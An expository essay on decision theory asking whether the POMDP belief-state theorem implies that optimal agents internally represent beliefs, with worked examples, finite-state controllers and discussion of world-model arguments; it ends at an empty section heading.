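# Whether belief-state sufficiency implies that optimal agents internally represent beliefs

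## The belief-state theorem and what it guarantees

In decision theory and control theory, a belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of a world that an agent cannot see directly, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. An agent here is anything that takes in observations and produces actions, such as a robot, a person or a trained neural network. A theorem from the 1960s shows that an agent acting on incomplete information can discard its record of the past, keep only the belief state, and still do as well as any agent could.

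The theorem is narrower than the summary above suggests. People argue, particularly about capable AI systems, that because beliefs are enough for acting optimally, a system that acts very well must have beliefs inside it, or at least some model of the world. Whether this argument works depends on the theorem's exact content.

### Acting on a world one cannot see

The standard setting is the partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. In a small example, the world is in state A or state B with equal odds. Five signals arrive one at a time, each indicating the true state with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The agent then names a state and receives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

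Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build a POMDP from these parts:

- A finite set of states, the ways the world might be. In the example there are two, A and B.
- A finite set of actions. The example has three: wait for the next signal, answer "A", answer "B".
- A transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. In the example the state never changes.
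- A reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate payoff of action a in state s.
- A finite set of observations, with an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. In the example this is 0.7 for the signal that matches the state and 0.3 for the other.

The model also needs a starting distribution, here 50–50. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the world reached that state.

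The history at any moment is the full sequence of observations and actions up to then. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. For problems without a fixed end, theorists keep the total finite by multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay.

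Some memory is necessary. In the example, an agent that uses only the latest signal is right 70% of the time, and the best policy does much better. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman point out in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* that even the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily poor, since two states that look identical may require different actions. Remembering the full history is always safe, but the number of possible histories grows quickly. Five two-valued signals make 32 possible histories, and twenty make more than a million. If the agent runs indefinitely, its history grows without limit, so it is useful to have a summary of the history instead.

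### How a belief changes

The belief state is the natural candidate. Write b(s) for the probability of state s given the history so far. When the agent takes action a and then observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each state s′:

b′(s′) = [ O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ] / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is the predicted probability that action a moved the world to s′, added up over all the states the world might have been in. The factor O(s′, a, o) then adjusts this prediction by how likely the new observation is in s′. The denominator is the total probability of seeing o, and dividing by it makes the new beliefs add up to 1. The proof below also uses the denominator as a forecast of the next observation.

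Kaelbling and colleagues give an example in which the state changes. Four squares stand in a row, the third is the goal, and the agent can tell only whether it is on the goal. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. An agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be on squares 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not find the goal. The prediction step puts probability 0.067 on square 1, 0.3 on square 2, 0.333 on the goal and 0.3 on square 4. Not seeing the goal removes the 0.333, and rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent moves east again and still does not find the goal, the beliefs become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so it is now fairly likely to be against the east wall.

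In the five-signal example nothing moves, so the prediction step drops out and only the correction remains. Suppose k signals have pointed to A and m to B. If the state is A, the probability of that exact sequence is 0.7ᵏ × 0.3ᵐ. If the state is B, it is 0.3ᵏ × 0.7ᵐ. The starting odds are even, so only the ratio of these two numbers matters, and the ratio depends only on the difference d = k − m:

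Pr(A | history) = 1 / (1 + (3/7)ᵈ)

For d = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the probability of A is 0.70, 0.845, 0.927, 0.967 and 0.986. For negative d, the probability of B takes the same values at the same |d|, and at d = 0 both probabilities are one half. For a given d, the order and total number of signals make no difference, so one A-signal alone and three A-signals against two B-signals both give 0.70.

Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent needs the whole distribution over states, not just the most likely state, because it also has to account for how uncertain it is. Their tiger problem shows why. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a reward is behind the other. Opening the door with the reward gives +10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1 and indicates the correct side with probability 0.85. Suppose the agent has one decision left and has heard the tiger once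 on the left. The tiger is on the left with probability 0.85, but opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening. After two sounds from the left, the probability is about 0.97 and the expected reward of opening the right-hand door is about +6.7. An agent that stored only "probably left" could not tell these two situations apart.

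The update formula requires a correct model of the environment, consisting of T, O and the starting distribution. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, count this as a serious limitation of the classical approach, because a learner that does not know how its environment works cannot run the formula. They also note that the belief state is strategy independent, meaning that two agents with the same observations and actions have the same belief state even if their policies differ. So for the purposes of the theorem, the belief state is a function of the history and the true model, and an outside observer could compute it for an agent that does no calculation at all.

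### Why the belief is enough

The argument uses two facts. First, the expected immediate reward of action a is Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), which depends on the history only through the belief state b. Second, b and a determine the probabilities of the possible next beliefs. The denominator of the update formula gives the probability of each next observation o, and b, a and o together determine the next belief.

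Sinha and Mahajan state these as general conditions on any summary that an agent updates step by step. They call a summary that satisfies both an "information state" and give a theorem that a policy that uses only an information state can match the best policy with access to the full history. The full history trivially qualifies, and the belief state qualifies by the two facts just given. A fixed window of recent observations in general does not. An agent that keeps only the last three of the five signals loses two that still bear on its chance of being right, and its accuracy falls to 78.4%.

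The proof works backwards from the last decision. With one decision left, the value of each action is its expected reward, which depends on the history only through b. So the best action can depend on b alone, and so does the value of choosing it. Call that value V₁(b). Now suppose that with k − 1 decisions left the best attainable value is already a function Vₖ₋₁ of the belief. With k decisions left, the value of taking action a and continuing optimally is

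Qₖ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₖ₋₁(bₐₒ)

where bₐₒ is the belief that results from taking a and observing o. Every term on the right is fixed by b and a. The first is the expected reward, the probabilities come from the denominator of the update, and the future values are functions of the next belief by assumption. Two histories with the same belief therefore give every action the same value. Choose an action with the highest value, settle any tie by a fixed rule, and the result is a policy that looks only at b and does as well as any policy that looks at everything. By induction this holds for any number of decisions.

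In problems with no end, if rewards lie between 0 and some maximum Rmax, those received after the first k steps add at most γᵏ Rmax / (1 − γ) to the total discounted reward. This bound goes to zero as k grows, so the finite-horizon values converge to a limit that is also a function of the belief, and a single rule from beliefs to actions, used at every step, is optimal.

Every such decision problem has at least one optimal policy that depends on the history only through the belief state. If the problem has a fixed end, the policy also depends on how many steps remain. This policy does as well as any policy that uses the full history. That includes randomized policies because, as Sinha and Mahajan note, letting the agent randomize would not raise the optimum.

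The proof constructs one optimal policy that depends on the past only through the belief, but other optimal policies need not have this form. When two actions tie, for example, a policy can choose between them using an irrelevant detail of the past and still be optimal. The proof also does not show that the belief is the smallest summary that works, and for some problems a coarser one is enough.

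The theorem is usually credited to Karl Johan Åström, whose *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965) is the standard reference. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, made the theorem usable for computation by showing that, with finitely many decisions left, the optimal value is a piecewise-linear, convex function of the state probabilities. This holds because the value of any fixed plan is linear in the belief, and the optimal value is the maximum of finitely many such linear functions. The 1998 paper by Kaelbling and colleagues presented this operations research work to an artificial intelligence audience. The theorem is often called the belief-MDP reduction because it turns a problem with hidden states into an ordinary, fully observed decision problem whose "states" are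 beliefs.

In the reduced problem, reward is a function of the agent's belief, so the agent may seem to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. Cassandra and colleagues answer that the agent cannot exploit this, because the update rule is fixed and correct and the agent cannot choose a more favorable belief. This answer holds only if the belief is the true posterior. An agent with a wrong model could apply the same formula and reach a confident distribution, but the theorem's guarantees would not apply.

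### The five signals, solved backwards

The same backward induction solves the five-signal example. Once all five signals are in, the agent should name the more probable state, and its chance of being right is the larger of the two probabilities. As a function of the belief in A, this value is a V, two straight lines meeting at one half, which is Smallwood and Sondik's result in its simplest form. Because five is odd, the signals can't tie, so exactly one answer is best, the one most signals favor.

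Working backward one signal at a time gives the table below. Each entry is the highest achievable probability of answering correctly, given how many signals have arrived and how far one side leads.

| Signals seen | Lead 0 | Lead 1 | Lead 2 | Lead 3 | Lead 4 | Lead 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | – | 0.700 | – | 0.927 | – | 0.986 |
| 4 | 0.700 | – | 0.845 | – | 0.967 | – |
| 3 | – | 0.784 | – | 0.927 | – | – |
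| 2 | 0.784 | – | 0.875 | – | – | – |
| 1 | – | 0.837 | – | – | – | – |
| 0 | 0.837 | – | – | – | – | – |

In the entry for four signals and a lead of two, the fifth and last signal extends the lead with probability 0.638, which raises the agent's chance of being right to 0.927. Otherwise it cuts the lead to one, and the chance falls to 0.700. The weighted average is 0.845, the same as the agent's chance before the signal arrived. The signal has no value in this case because it cannot change which side has the majority. When the first four signals are evenly split, the fifth raises the agent's chance of being right from 0.5 to 0.700.

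The bottom row gives the value of the whole problem, which is the 83.7% probability that the best policy answers correctly. Adding the probabilities that three, four or five signals are correct (0.309, 0.360 and 0.168) gives the same figure, since the majority vote is right in those cases. No rule for turning the 32 possible sequences into an answer does better, and the best policy needs only the belief, which takes one of six values at the end.

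These results describe what an agent could safely retain, not what an optimal agent does retain. The usual picture of a POMDP agent makes it easy to confuse the two. Kaelbling and colleagues draw the agent as a state estimator that updates the belief and a policy that turns the belief into an action. An agent built this way can be optimal, but the same paper shows that one can often compile the finished policy into a graph that selects actions "without any explicit representation of the belief state". In the tiger problem, starting from even odds, an agent following the graph listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

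*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through two readings of a noisy sensor and notes that the compression is exact when a recurrent network (one that carries an internal state from step to step) "learns to maintain two numbers" in place of the whole observation history. Read literally, this is right, because a network that stored the two probabilities would lose nothing. But it leaves open whether a network trained only to answer well will store them. Suppose an agent gets the five-signal problem right 83.7% of the time, the highest rate possible. After four A-signals and one B-signal, the probability of A is 0.927, and the agent answers "A". Does it therefore represent 0.927, or anything equivalent, internally?

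## Why a sufficient statistic need not be a necessary one

The theorem leaves that question open. An agent that is right 83.7% of the time might be working in any of several ways. It is easy to run together four different claims:

1. Some optimal policy factors through the belief state. That is, its action depends on the history only by way of the belief.
2. Every optimal policy factors through the belief state.
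3. Every optimal agent has a memory state that determines the belief. The memory state is whatever the agent retains of its history when it acts. It determines the belief if histories with different beliefs always leave different memory states.
4. Every optimal agent computes the belief at some point on the way to its action.

The backward-induction proof establishes the first claim. The other three are false in general, though some of them hold under extra conditions.

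Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, calls the classical results constructive. They give a way to build an optimal agent around a belief state or a world model, but they do not prove that every optimal agent needs one. John Wentworth makes a similar complaint in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) about a 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, which people often quote as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. On Wentworth's reading, Conant and Ashby prove that every optimal regulator without needless noise is equivalent to one that first reconstructs the state of the system and then acts on the reconstruction. "Equivalent" here means that the two respond identically to the same inputs, so the result does not show that the first regulator reconstructs anything.

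### Optimal policies that do not follow the belief

The claim that every optimal policy factors through the belief is nearly true. Suppose that an optimal policy, at some history it has a chance of reaching, chose an action worth ε less than the best one available. Switching to the best action there, and acting optimally afterwards, would raise the expected total reward by at least ε times the probability of reaching that history, discounted for the delay. This is impossible because the policy is already optimal. An optimal policy therefore picks an action of the highest value at every history it has a chance of reaching.

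The optimal action values depend only on the belief and, in a problem with a fixed end, on the number of decisions left. If these determine a single best action, an optimal policy must take that action after every history it reaches, so two histories that match in these respects lead to the same action.

The restriction to histories the policy reaches matters a little. In the tiger problem, an optimal agent that starts from even odds always listens before opening a door. Its policy may still contain a rule for what to do after opening a door on the first move, and that rule can be absurd or depend on an irrelevant detail without reducing the agent's expected reward.

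An optimal policy can act differently on the same belief when there is a tie. With four signals instead of five, the signals can split two against two, which leaves the belief at one half, so either answer is right half the time. A policy can follow the majority when there is one and otherwise repeat the first signal. It then answers "A" after A, A, B, B and "B" after B, B, A, A, although the belief is the same in both cases. This policy is right 78.4% of the time, the most any policy can achieve with four signals. A policy that ignores the fourth signal and follows the majority of the first three does equally well.

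The five-signal version also has ties if the rules let the agent answer early. Once three of the first four signals point to A, answering at once and waiting both give 0.845. An agent could answer immediately after A, A, B, A but wait for the last signal after B, A, A, A and still be optimal.

One could dismiss ties between optimal policies as coincidences, and one result partly supports this. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers environments whose state the agent can see and whose transition probabilities are all drawn at random. For any reward that is not the same in every state, the environments with more than one optimal policy form a set of measure zero, so the chance of drawing one is zero.

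The two-against-two tie above is a coincidence and disappears if the starting odds change to 51–49. The early-answer tie survives any small change to the odds or to the reliability of the signals, because answering "A" now and answering "A" one step later lead to the same result. If each action's transition probabilities are drawn separately at random, two actions almost never have the same effect. But problems that people design often contain actions with the same effect, and many other problems probably do too. A small penalty for waiting would remove the tie, but it would also change the problem.

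Wentworth handles ties by calling different choices in identical situations "unnecessary complexity" and considering only the simplest optimal regulators. This restores the claim by assuming that the agent's behavior has no needless variation. Optimal performance does not imply this assumption, since the policies above are optimal despite such variation.

### Optimal agents whose memory does not hold the belief

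If each belief has one best action, every optimal policy's action is a function of the belief on the histories the policy reaches. This does not imply that the agent has the belief available. Equal beliefs must produce equal actions, but any number of different beliefs may also produce the same action.

In the extreme case, one action is always best. If the five signals stay the same but a correct "A" earns 100 and a correct "B" earns 1, then "A" is the unique best answer after all 32 sequences. Even after five B-signals in a row, the strongest possible evidence against A, the probability of A is 0.014, so the expected reward is about 1.4 for answering "A" and about 0.99 for answering "B". An agent that always answers "A" and remembers nothing is therefore optimal. Its policy factors through the belief, as any constant function does, but its single memory state goes with six different beliefs,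 from 0.014 to 0.986. Giving different histories the same memory state is called aliasing, and this agent aliases all 32 sequences without losing any reward.

Nayebi discusses constant policies in a related setting, where an agent's bets reveal what it knows about an environment's transition probabilities. When goals extend only one step ahead, a constant or trivial policy can perform well enough without an accurate model. Such policies fail once goals require coordination over several steps.

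In a less degenerate problem, the agent has to respond to what it sees. The world produces signals as before, but after each one the agent receives a reward of 1 for naming that signal, rather than the state behind it. (Formally, the state now consists of the hidden A or B and the latest signal, and the belief covers both.) The only optimal policy is to repeat the latest signal. The probability of A still changes with the evidence as before. It is 0.986 after five A-signals, and 0.073 after four B-signals followed by one A-signal. An agent that retains only the latest signal has the same memory state in both cases and acts optimally in both.

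Problems like this are unusual. Most require some memory, as the original five-signal problem does, but that is a much weaker requirement than having enough memory to determine the whole distribution.

Randomness can also replace memory. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives an example with three states and two actions. The first two states look identical to the agent, and reaching the third requires both actions. A deterministic rule that reacts only to the latest observation repeats one action forever and never reaches the third state. An agent that ignores its observations and picks an action at random on every step reaches it with probability 1, and since the goal has no deadline, no policy can do better.

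Cifuentes finds the same pattern with much longer goals, which require the agent to bring about a given transition a certain number of times. One optimal policy chooses its first action based on how the environment works, then acts at random for the rest of the episode. Cifuentes uses such first choices to recover the transition probabilities. So an agent can have information about how its environment works without keeping track of which state it is in. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might undo the result, which seems right, because acting at random is optimal only when taking longer carries no penalty.

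Some engineers deliberately avoid tracking beliefs. Sinha and Mahajan study agents that act on a local state, which the agent can update without a model of the environment. One reason they give is that tracking a belief often takes too much computation for a robot's hardware. Such agents are often not optimal, but they show that an agent can use a memory to choose actions without that memory determining the belief.

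### Optimal agents that never work the belief out

An agent's memory can determine the belief without the agent computing it. The simplest example is an agent that stores its raw history, which trivially determines the belief even if the agent infers nothing from it.

For the five signals, such an agent could store a table with 32 rows, one for each possible sequence, with "A" as the answer in sixteen rows and "B" in the other sixteen. When the fifth signal arrives, the agent finds the matching row and gives its answer. There are about 4.3 billion ways to fill in the table, and only one reaches 83.7%, because every sequence can occur and none leaves a tie. Optimality therefore determines every entry in the table, but it does not determine whether the agent that gives those answers looks them up, counts signals or applies Bayes' rule.

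After four A-signals and one B-signal, the table agent has the sequence in memory and answers "A", but the probability of A, 0.927, is not stored anywhere in the agent. The sequence determines this probability only in combination with the reliability of the signals. If each signal were correct with probability 0.6, the same sequence would give A a probability of 0.771, and at 0.9 it would be 0.999. The best table is identical in all three cases. An outside observer who knows the reliability can calculate the belief from the agent's memory, but the agent contains nothing that would let it do the same.

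Nayebi proves something similar for agents that do far more than answer one question. Suppose an agent's future observations will be all 0s with probability r > 1/2 and all 1s otherwise, and the agent has not yet seen which. It is offered every possible even-odds bet on what it will observe. The only optimal choice for each bet is to bet that the event will happen if a run of 0s would make it happen, and against it otherwise. These choices are the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.95, so choosing optimally on every bet does not reveal r. An agent that held only "0 is more likely" could make all the same choices.

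The designer could fill in the table by working out the beliefs, but a blind search would also succeed. The search starts with any table, changes the answer in one row, plays many games, and keeps the change if the average score goes up. Repeating this for each row produces the one optimal table without anyone calculating the probability of A.

Tables are also part of the theory. Kaelbling and colleagues build optimal value functions from "policy trees", branching plans that specify an action and then, for each possible observation, the next action. The 32-row table is the bottom layer of such a tree, below 31 nodes at which the agent waits. One tree is typically best for a whole range of beliefs, and an agent that has started on it can follow the branches to the end without updating its belief. In the tiger problem with two decisions left, one plan is best whenever the probability that the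 tiger is on the left is between 0.61 and 0.98: listen, then open the right-hand door if the sound comes from the left, and otherwise listen again. An agent in the middle of that plan needs to know only its place in the plan. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that a tree is not necessarily an efficient way to store a complicated policy. The size of such tables is a serious reason to doubt that real agents work this way, but the theorem does not take memory requirements into account.

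Information measures also do not show that optimal agents represent beliefs. For randomly drawn environments with n states and m actions, Harwood and colleagues calculate that learning which policy is optimal gives exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the transition probabilities. With ten states and four actions, that is 20 bits. A list of ten actions, one per state, carries those 20 bits without modeling anything, and Harwood and colleagues explicitly make no claim about what form a world model inside the agent would take.

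### The case for expecting beliefs anyway

The best reply to these counterexamples, and a strong one, is that the belief is still the summary to expect even if they are all correct. The belief depends on how the world works and what the agent has seen, but not on the agent's goals, so the same belief serves every reward function. A memory tailored to one reward function may be useless under the next. The counterexamples mostly rely on a single, fixed and rather undemanding task.

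In the five-signal example, let a correct "B" earn 1 and a correct "A" earn x, which the agent learns only after the last signal. The agent should answer "A" when x is greater than (3/7)ᵈ, where d is the lead of A-signals over B-signals. With x = 100, the answer is always "A", as before. With x = 0.03, the answer is "A" after a lead of five and "B" after a lead of three, so an agent that had forgotten which of the two leads it saw would lose reward. If x can be any positive number, the agent has to keep all six possible leads apart, and the lead determines the belief.

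The reply depends on premises about the agent and its tasks that the theorem does not contain. Wentworth lists four:

- The agent makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in stages, so the agent must carry something forward from the earlier stage.
- Storage is costly, and the agent keeps as little as it can without losing performance.
- Later information can set the agent many different tasks, enough that for any two different beliefs there is some task on which the best choice differs.

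Under these conditions, and assuming a unique optimal policy to keep the proof simple, what the agent retains matches the posterior one to one. The variety of tasks rules out an agent that always answers "A", and the storage penalty rules out one that keeps the raw history, which distinguishes 32 cases where six are enough. Nayebi assumes only low average regret, that is, a small shortfall from the best achievable performance, rather than exact optimality. The tasks must still separate the histories by a clear margin because, as Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can guarantee that an agent preserves a distinction its goals never test.

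The variety premise is stronger than it looks, because even an infinite family of tasks may not require an agent to represent its full belief. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) analyzes a choice between two actions, each of which leads to an uncertain point on a plane. The cost is the squared distance from a goal, which can be any point on the plane. Expanding the squares shows that the difference in expected cost between the actions depends on the agent's belief through only three numbers: the two coordinates of the gap between the expected landing points, and the gap in expected squared distance from the origin. Different beliefs that agree on these numbers call for the same action whatever the goal, so an agent could act optimally on every task in the family without representing the full belief.

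Even when all the premises hold, they support the conclusion that the agent's memory determines the posterior, not that the agent computes it. Wentworth allows that the agent may encode the posterior in any way. In the five-signal problem with late payoffs, the agent could keep a running count that goes up by one for each A-signal and down by one for each B-signal. The count corresponds one-to-one with the posterior, and the agent can keep it without multiplying or dividing probabilities. Whether such a count is itself a belief depends on what one requires of a representation.

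## When the best action depends on less than the belief

With late payoffs, the agent needs all six values of its count, because for any two of them some payoff makes different answers optimal. In the original five-signal problem, where a correct answer always earns 1, an optimal agent can remember less. How much less depends on which histories it can treat alike without losing reward.

### Histories that can share a plan

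Two histories are decision-equivalent if the same plan is optimal after both, where a plan is a rule for acting at every remaining step given what the agent observes. Suppose the agent must see all five signals before answering. The probability of A is 0.967 after A, A, A, A and 0.845 after B, A, A, A, but the fifth signal cannot overturn either lead. Answering A regardless of the fifth signal is optimal after both histories, so they are decision-equivalent. After A, A, B, B, the best plan is instead to answer with whatever the fifth signal is.

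Four signals can produce 16 histories and five beliefs, but the histories fall into only three decision-equivalent classes. A leads by two or four signals in five histories, B leads by two or four in another five, and the signals are tied in the remaining six. After the fifth signal there are 32 histories and six beliefs but only two classes, one for each answer.

| Signals seen | Histories | Beliefs | Classes that share a best plan | Classes that share a best action now |
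|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Grouping histories by best plan never gives more classes than grouping them by belief, because histories with the same belief and the same number of signals to come have the same optimal plans. The two groupings give equal numbers of classes through the third signal. After that signal, a lead of three is safe, but two B-signals would reverse a lead of one for A, so these leads need different plans. With later signals, the number of beliefs keeps growing, while the number of best-plan classes falls because fewer outcomes remain open.

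The last column is smaller still. Until the fifth signal arrives, the agent can only wait, so a summary used only to choose the present action could be empty. But if the agent's memory is empty when the fifth signal arrives, it can do no better than repeat that signal, which is right 70% of the time instead of 83.7%. A summary is action-sufficient if it determines an optimal action at the present step. It is updatable if the agent can work out the next summary from the current one, its action and the new observation. An agent that can't go back to the history needs a summary with both properties.

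After the fifth signal, the sign of the lead (which side is ahead) is enough to answer optimally. But an agent that remembers only the sign can't always update it when a new signal arrives. Suppose it knows after three signals only that A is ahead, and the fourth signal is a B. If A's lead was three, A will stay ahead whatever the fifth signal is. If it was one, the signals are now tied and the agent should follow the fifth. The agent can't distinguish these cases because it didn't store the size of the lead.

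Grouping histories by a shared best plan avoids this problem. If one plan is optimal after two histories, the rest of that plan is optimal after both histories are extended by the same signal. An agent that knows how many signals have arrived can therefore work out its next class from its current class and the next signal. No step has more than four classes, so four memory states are enough. Fewer are not enough, because the four classes after the third signal require four different plans.

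Ivanov (2025), in *POMDP Categorization Based on Agent Memory*, analyzes almost the same task: an agent sees five two-valued observations and must then report whether a given value came up at least three times. Four memory states suffice there too, even for an agent that does not know which step it is on, because it can count occurrences of the value and stop at three. Ivanov points out that after four observations, counts of zero and one have the same future, since neither can reach three, yet the counter stores them as different states. An agent that merges all histories with the same future needs more than four states. Without a clock, a memory state has to be reused at several steps, and the count is easier to reuse than the merged classes.

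The same counter solves the five-signal problem optimally if it counts A-signals. At the end, its states 0, 1 and 2 correspond to probabilities of A of 0.014, 0.073 and 0.30, while the state "three or more" covers 0.70, 0.927 and 0.986. So an observer who knows the model could recover the agent's posterior when most signals are B, but not when most are A, although the agent's behavior is symmetrical.

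The definition is more complicated when plans tie, because there may be several smallest summaries. In the four-signal version of the problem, either answer is optimal after A, A, B, B, so that history can share a plan with histories in which A leads or with those in which B leads, though these two groups cannot share a plan with each other. We therefore have to choose an optimal policy before we can determine which histories it treats alike.

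### How the reward divides up the beliefs

The grouping of beliefs has a simple geometry. Let b be the probability of A after four signals. There are four ways to turn the fifth signal into an answer. Always answering "A" is right with probability b, and always answering "B" with probability 1 − b. Repeating the signal is right with probability 0.7 whatever b is, and contradicting it with probability 0.3. Each of these is a straight line in b, and the best achievable value is the highest of them:

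V(b) = max(b, 1 − b, 0.7)

Contradicting the signal is never best. The lines for the other three plans cross at b = 0.3 and b = 0.7, which divides the beliefs into three regions with one best plan each. The beliefs that can occur after four signals are 0.033, 0.155, 0.5, 0.845 and 0.967. Two fall in each outer region and one in the middle, which gives the three classes.

This is an example of Smallwood and Sondik's piecewise-linear value function. With more hidden states, the lines become planes and the regions become flat-sided blocks of the belief space. Kaelbling and colleagues describe how to find the blocks by comparing the plans' values and discarding plans that are not best at any belief. In principle, every possible plan could be best at some belief, but they report that this seems to be rare.

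Each region of beliefs has its own optimal plan, but the plans for neighboring regions may begin with the same action. In the tiger problem with two decisions left, the best action is to listen, whatever the agent believes, but there are five regions because the best action after listening varies. Whichever sound it hears, the agent should open the right-hand door next if its initial probability that the tiger is on the left is above 0.98, and listen again if that probability is between 0.39 and 0.61.

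The regions also depend on the payoffs. If a correct "B" earned 3 instead of 1, then after four signals "answer B whatever comes" would be best for any b below about 0.56, repeating the fifth signal would be best from there to 0.875, and "answer A whatever comes" would be best above that. The histories would still fall into three classes, but a lead of two for A would no longer be grouped with a lead of four, and an even split would be grouped with the histories in which B is ahead.

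### Finite-state controllers

When a problem goes on indefinitely, the question is whether a fixed number of memory states can be enough. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed set of memory states and a rule for moving between them. Yu and Bertsekas (2008), in *On Near Optimality of the Set of Finite-State Controllers for Average Cost*, describe it as an automaton that takes in observations and outputs actions, possibly with randomness in both the memory transitions and the actions. Keeping the last k observations is a special case. Other controllers can use their memory better by storing a key event indefinitely. For example, one bit can record whether an alarm has ever sounded, while any fixed-length window of recent observations eventually drops the alarm.

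The regions of the value function sometimes supply such a controller directly. If every belief in a region moves into the same next region after a given observation, the agent only needs to keep track of the region. Cassandra and colleagues turned the solutions of test problems into controllers this way. For most of the problems, the controller had at most thirty memory states. The largest problem had 23 hidden states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and its controller had only four memory states. These were small problems for testing an algorithm, so the results are weak evidence about large ones.

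The tiger problem is the usual illustration, but it is a less clear case of coarse memory than it first appears. In the repeating version, the tiger goes behind a random door again each time the agent opens one. The optimal controller for an agent that starts from even odds has five memory states, three for listening and two for opening a door, because the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Under this policy, the agent's belief that the tiger is on the left can only be 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97. Each memory state corresponds to one of these values, so the controller distinguishes every belief the agent can reach, even though it contains no probabilities.

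Kaelbling and colleagues also solved the problem with less reliable hearing. If listening is right with probability 0.65 instead of 0.85, the agent has to hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before it opens a door. Counted as before, this takes eleven memory states, nine for listening and two for opening a door. The problem still has two hidden states and three actions. Kaelbling and colleagues note that no one knows how to bound the size of the optimal controller from the size of the problem.

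In a small grid problem from Cassandra and colleagues, the optimal controller uses the same memory state for different beliefs. An agent starts somewhere on a four-by-four grid where all squares look the same except the goal in the lower right corner. The controller has two memory states, one for moving down and one for moving right, and the agent alternates between them until it reaches the goal. Each time it returns to the "down" state without having reached the goal, its belief about where it is has changed, but its plan has not. In the tiger problem, by contrast, every new sound changes what the agent should do later.

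Some infinite-horizon problems have a value function with infinitely many regions, and then this construction gives no finite controller. Yu and Bertsekas show that finite memory can still come close when the goal is to minimize long-run average cost, assuming the best achievable average is the same from every starting distribution. For any margin, some finite-state controller is within that margin of the best from every starting distribution, though the memory may have to grow as the margin shrinks. Without the assumption, this can fail. Suppose the world stays forever in one of two states that call for different actions, and observations give no information about which. The right action then depends entirely on the starting odds, so a single controller that isn't given those odds cannot be near-optimal for all of them.

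### Parts of the belief that no action uses

A belief covers everything in the description of the state, relevant or not. Suppose the state in the five-signal problem also includes whether it is raining, and the agent sees a window that is often foggy when it rains. The full belief then covers the four combinations of A or B with wet or dry. If the rain is unrelated to A or B, the signals and the reward, the probability of A is enough to choose the best action. It predicts the expected reward and its own next value, which are the two conditions Sinha and Mahajan set for an information state.

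An agent can safely drop a feature only if the feature has no effect on reward, either directly or through what the agent learns about other features. Suppose the agent's reward depends only on naming A or B correctly, and its signals are correct with probability 0.9 in dry weather and 0.6 in wet weather. One A-signal on a dry day then outweighs two B-signals on wet days, because the odds on A are 9 divided by 1.5², or 4 to 1. The agent has to know the weather to weigh the signals correctly, even though rain never enters the reward.

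Linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in engineering, is a subtler case. An agent tries to keep a quantity x near zero. It has a belief about x with mean m and variance v. Choosing action u moves the quantity to x + u + w, where w is random noise with mean zero and variance q, and the cost is the square of the new position plus r times u². The expected cost is

(m + u)² + v + q + r·u²

The variance v adds the same amount whatever the agent does, so it does not affect the best action, which is u = −m / (1 + r). If r is 1 and the mean is 10, the agent should choose −5 however uncertain it is about x. This extends to many steps, because in a linear system the agent's actions do not change how uncertain it will be later. Control engineers call the result certainty equivalence. In the tiger problem, by contrast, whether the agent should act at all depends on how uncertain it is.

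The mean is action-sufficient, but the agent may need more than the mean to update it. Compare an agent that is certain x is 0 with one that thinks x is either −10 or 10, with equal odds. Both beliefs have mean 0, so both agents should do nothing. If a sensor then reads about 10, the first agent's mean stays at 0, while the second agent's jumps to nearly 10. An agent that stored only the mean would not know how far to move it.

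The difficulty disappears if the starting belief and all the noise are Gaussian (bell-shaped). The belief then stays Gaussian, and its variance depends on neither the readings nor the actions, so a designer can compute the variance schedule in advance. The agent needs only the mean and a clock, which together with the model determine the whole belief. Sinha and Mahajan list this problem among those with a simpler information state than the belief, along with certain machine-repair problems. In one of these, the agent needs to remember only the machine's condition at the last inspection and the time since then, which also determine the belief. In both cases, the agent's summary is a shorter way of writing the belief down and loses none of its information.

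### Ranking summaries by what they preserve

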